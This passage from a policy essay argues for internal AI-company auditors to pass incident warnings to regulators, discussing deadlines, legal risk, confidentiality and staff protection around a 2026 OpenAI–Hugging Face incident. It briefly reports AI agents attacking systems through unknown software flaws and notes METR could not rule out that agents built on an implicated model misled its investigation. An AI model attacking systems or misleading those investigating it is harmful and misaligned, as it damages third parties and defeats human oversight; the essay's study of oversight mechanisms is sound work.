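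There is also no sign that OpenAI's chief executive would have withheld a report. The company published the news within a day of making the connection. But what some staff knew in May and June did not reach the people who could act on it. The pass-through rule helps with that problem because it puts the auditor's words in front of the chief executive. An inspector general's letter and an auditor's warning both go through the head of the organization, but a fallback is needed only when that person is hostile, not when they are uninformed.

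For a continuing danger, the best arrangement is probably for the auditor to send the report to the chief executive and the board's safety committee at the same time. The chief executive would then have one day to send it to the regulator with any comments. If no proof of delivery had arrived by the second day, the auditor would send it to the regulator directly. For refused records or broken commitments, where a few days make little difference, the chief executive could have the full seven days.

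Even then, a regulator that received a report on 6 July might not have been able to stop the restart. A company policy could do more by keeping a test on hold until the chief executive has answered the auditor in writing. The policy should impose the hold, rather than the auditor, because an auditor, like an inspector general, should not run what they audit.

### A short notice first

Arnold and Llerena think that many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have longer deadlines than this so that staff can concentrate on fixing the problem. That is sensible once a breach is over, but it fits the warnings of June and July less well, because nobody knew then that the dangerous part was still to come.

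They also suggest that if full reporting would get in the way of the response, the company could send a simple notice first and a thorough report afterwards, which resolves most of the disagreement. An auditor's first notice could be a single page covering what happened and when, which systems it affected, whether it was continuing and whom the company had told.

The full account takes much longer. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a complete investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. METR's study appeared on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI made the connection. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took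 part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it.

METR also worked by invitation. OpenAI set the dates and questions and could redact anything that was not public. The study did not cover how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change. METR says its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting researchers affected some judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. An internal auditor with a standing right to records could have asked, without an invitation, why the test continued after 27 June and who approved the restart, but would still depend on the company for a salary.

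### Objections

Whoever received the audit unit's reports would be too weak. Congress can cut an agency's budget, change its powers and compel testimony. No private trust or board committee can do all of that to an AI company, and state regulators can impose only modest penalties. New York's maximum fine of $3 million is at most 0.6% of the annual revenue of any company with the extra duties. Even Congress's powers had little effect in the Chemical Safety Board case until a committee chose to use them.

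A company could partly make up for this by agreeing in advance to answer the recipient's questions and produce documents within a fixed time. Arnold and Llerena want the law to give agencies investigative powers, which would be stronger because the company couldn't withdraw them. Congress could also use its own powers, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) urged in July. A committee is more likely to start an inquiry if someone has told it there is something to investigate.

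If an AI company's own auditor described a danger in a memo a week before it caused harm, an injured party's lawyer could use the memo as evidence against the company. For that reason, some company lawyers would advise against having a channel for such warnings at all.

Much of the evidence would already exist in alert logs and incident tickets. The auditor's report adds a plain statement that the problem was serious, which makes the report useful to the recipient but could hurt the company in court. Keeping the first notice to facts would reduce that risk. Acting on the notice would also help, since a company that stopped a test after a warning would be much easier to defend than one that continued. Confidentiality and legal privilege still limit what an auditor may send, and an exemption from public records law does not by itself keep the company's own copy out of a lawsuit.

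The harder problem is that the company can avoid creating such documents. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, companies have a reason to do fewer or weaker assessments. The same would apply to audits. The board would need to set a minimum programme of audit work so that managers couldn't avoid bad findings by declining to fund audits.

A report might leak secrets, such as how a company trains its models or the details of an unfixed flaw in widely used software. In July, the agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which other organisations also run.

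States have already had to keep AI companies' reports confidential. California must limit access to reports about internal use of models to people who need to know, and both California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange such reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The one-page notice would also contain little sensitive information.

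METR's arrangement with OpenAI is a useful precedent for the full report. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but METR stated at the top whether the removals included anything important to its conclusions. An auditor could do the same, so the recipient would know if a chief executive had cut too much. If the report is secret, the public can't tell whether a regulator has ignored it, which is another reason to publish the counts.

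Schuett hopes that worried employees will be able to go to internal audit, but they may be less willing to do so if the auditor might write to a regulator the next day. The engineers who let the test continue on 27 June made a judgement call, and people in that position would be understandably reluctant to explain themselves to someone who reports to the state.

The report should therefore leave out the names of junior staff and of anyone who raised the concern, much as inspectors general must protect whistleblowers' identities. Defining what triggers a report would also help, because employees would know beforehand which events the auditor has to report and which conversations can stay private. Some might talk more freely if they thought the company would act on what they said. Nobody seems to have tested how this kind of reporting affects employees' willingness to talk at an AI company,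 but a company that adopted it could compare how many concerns staff brought to the auditors in the year before and the year after.
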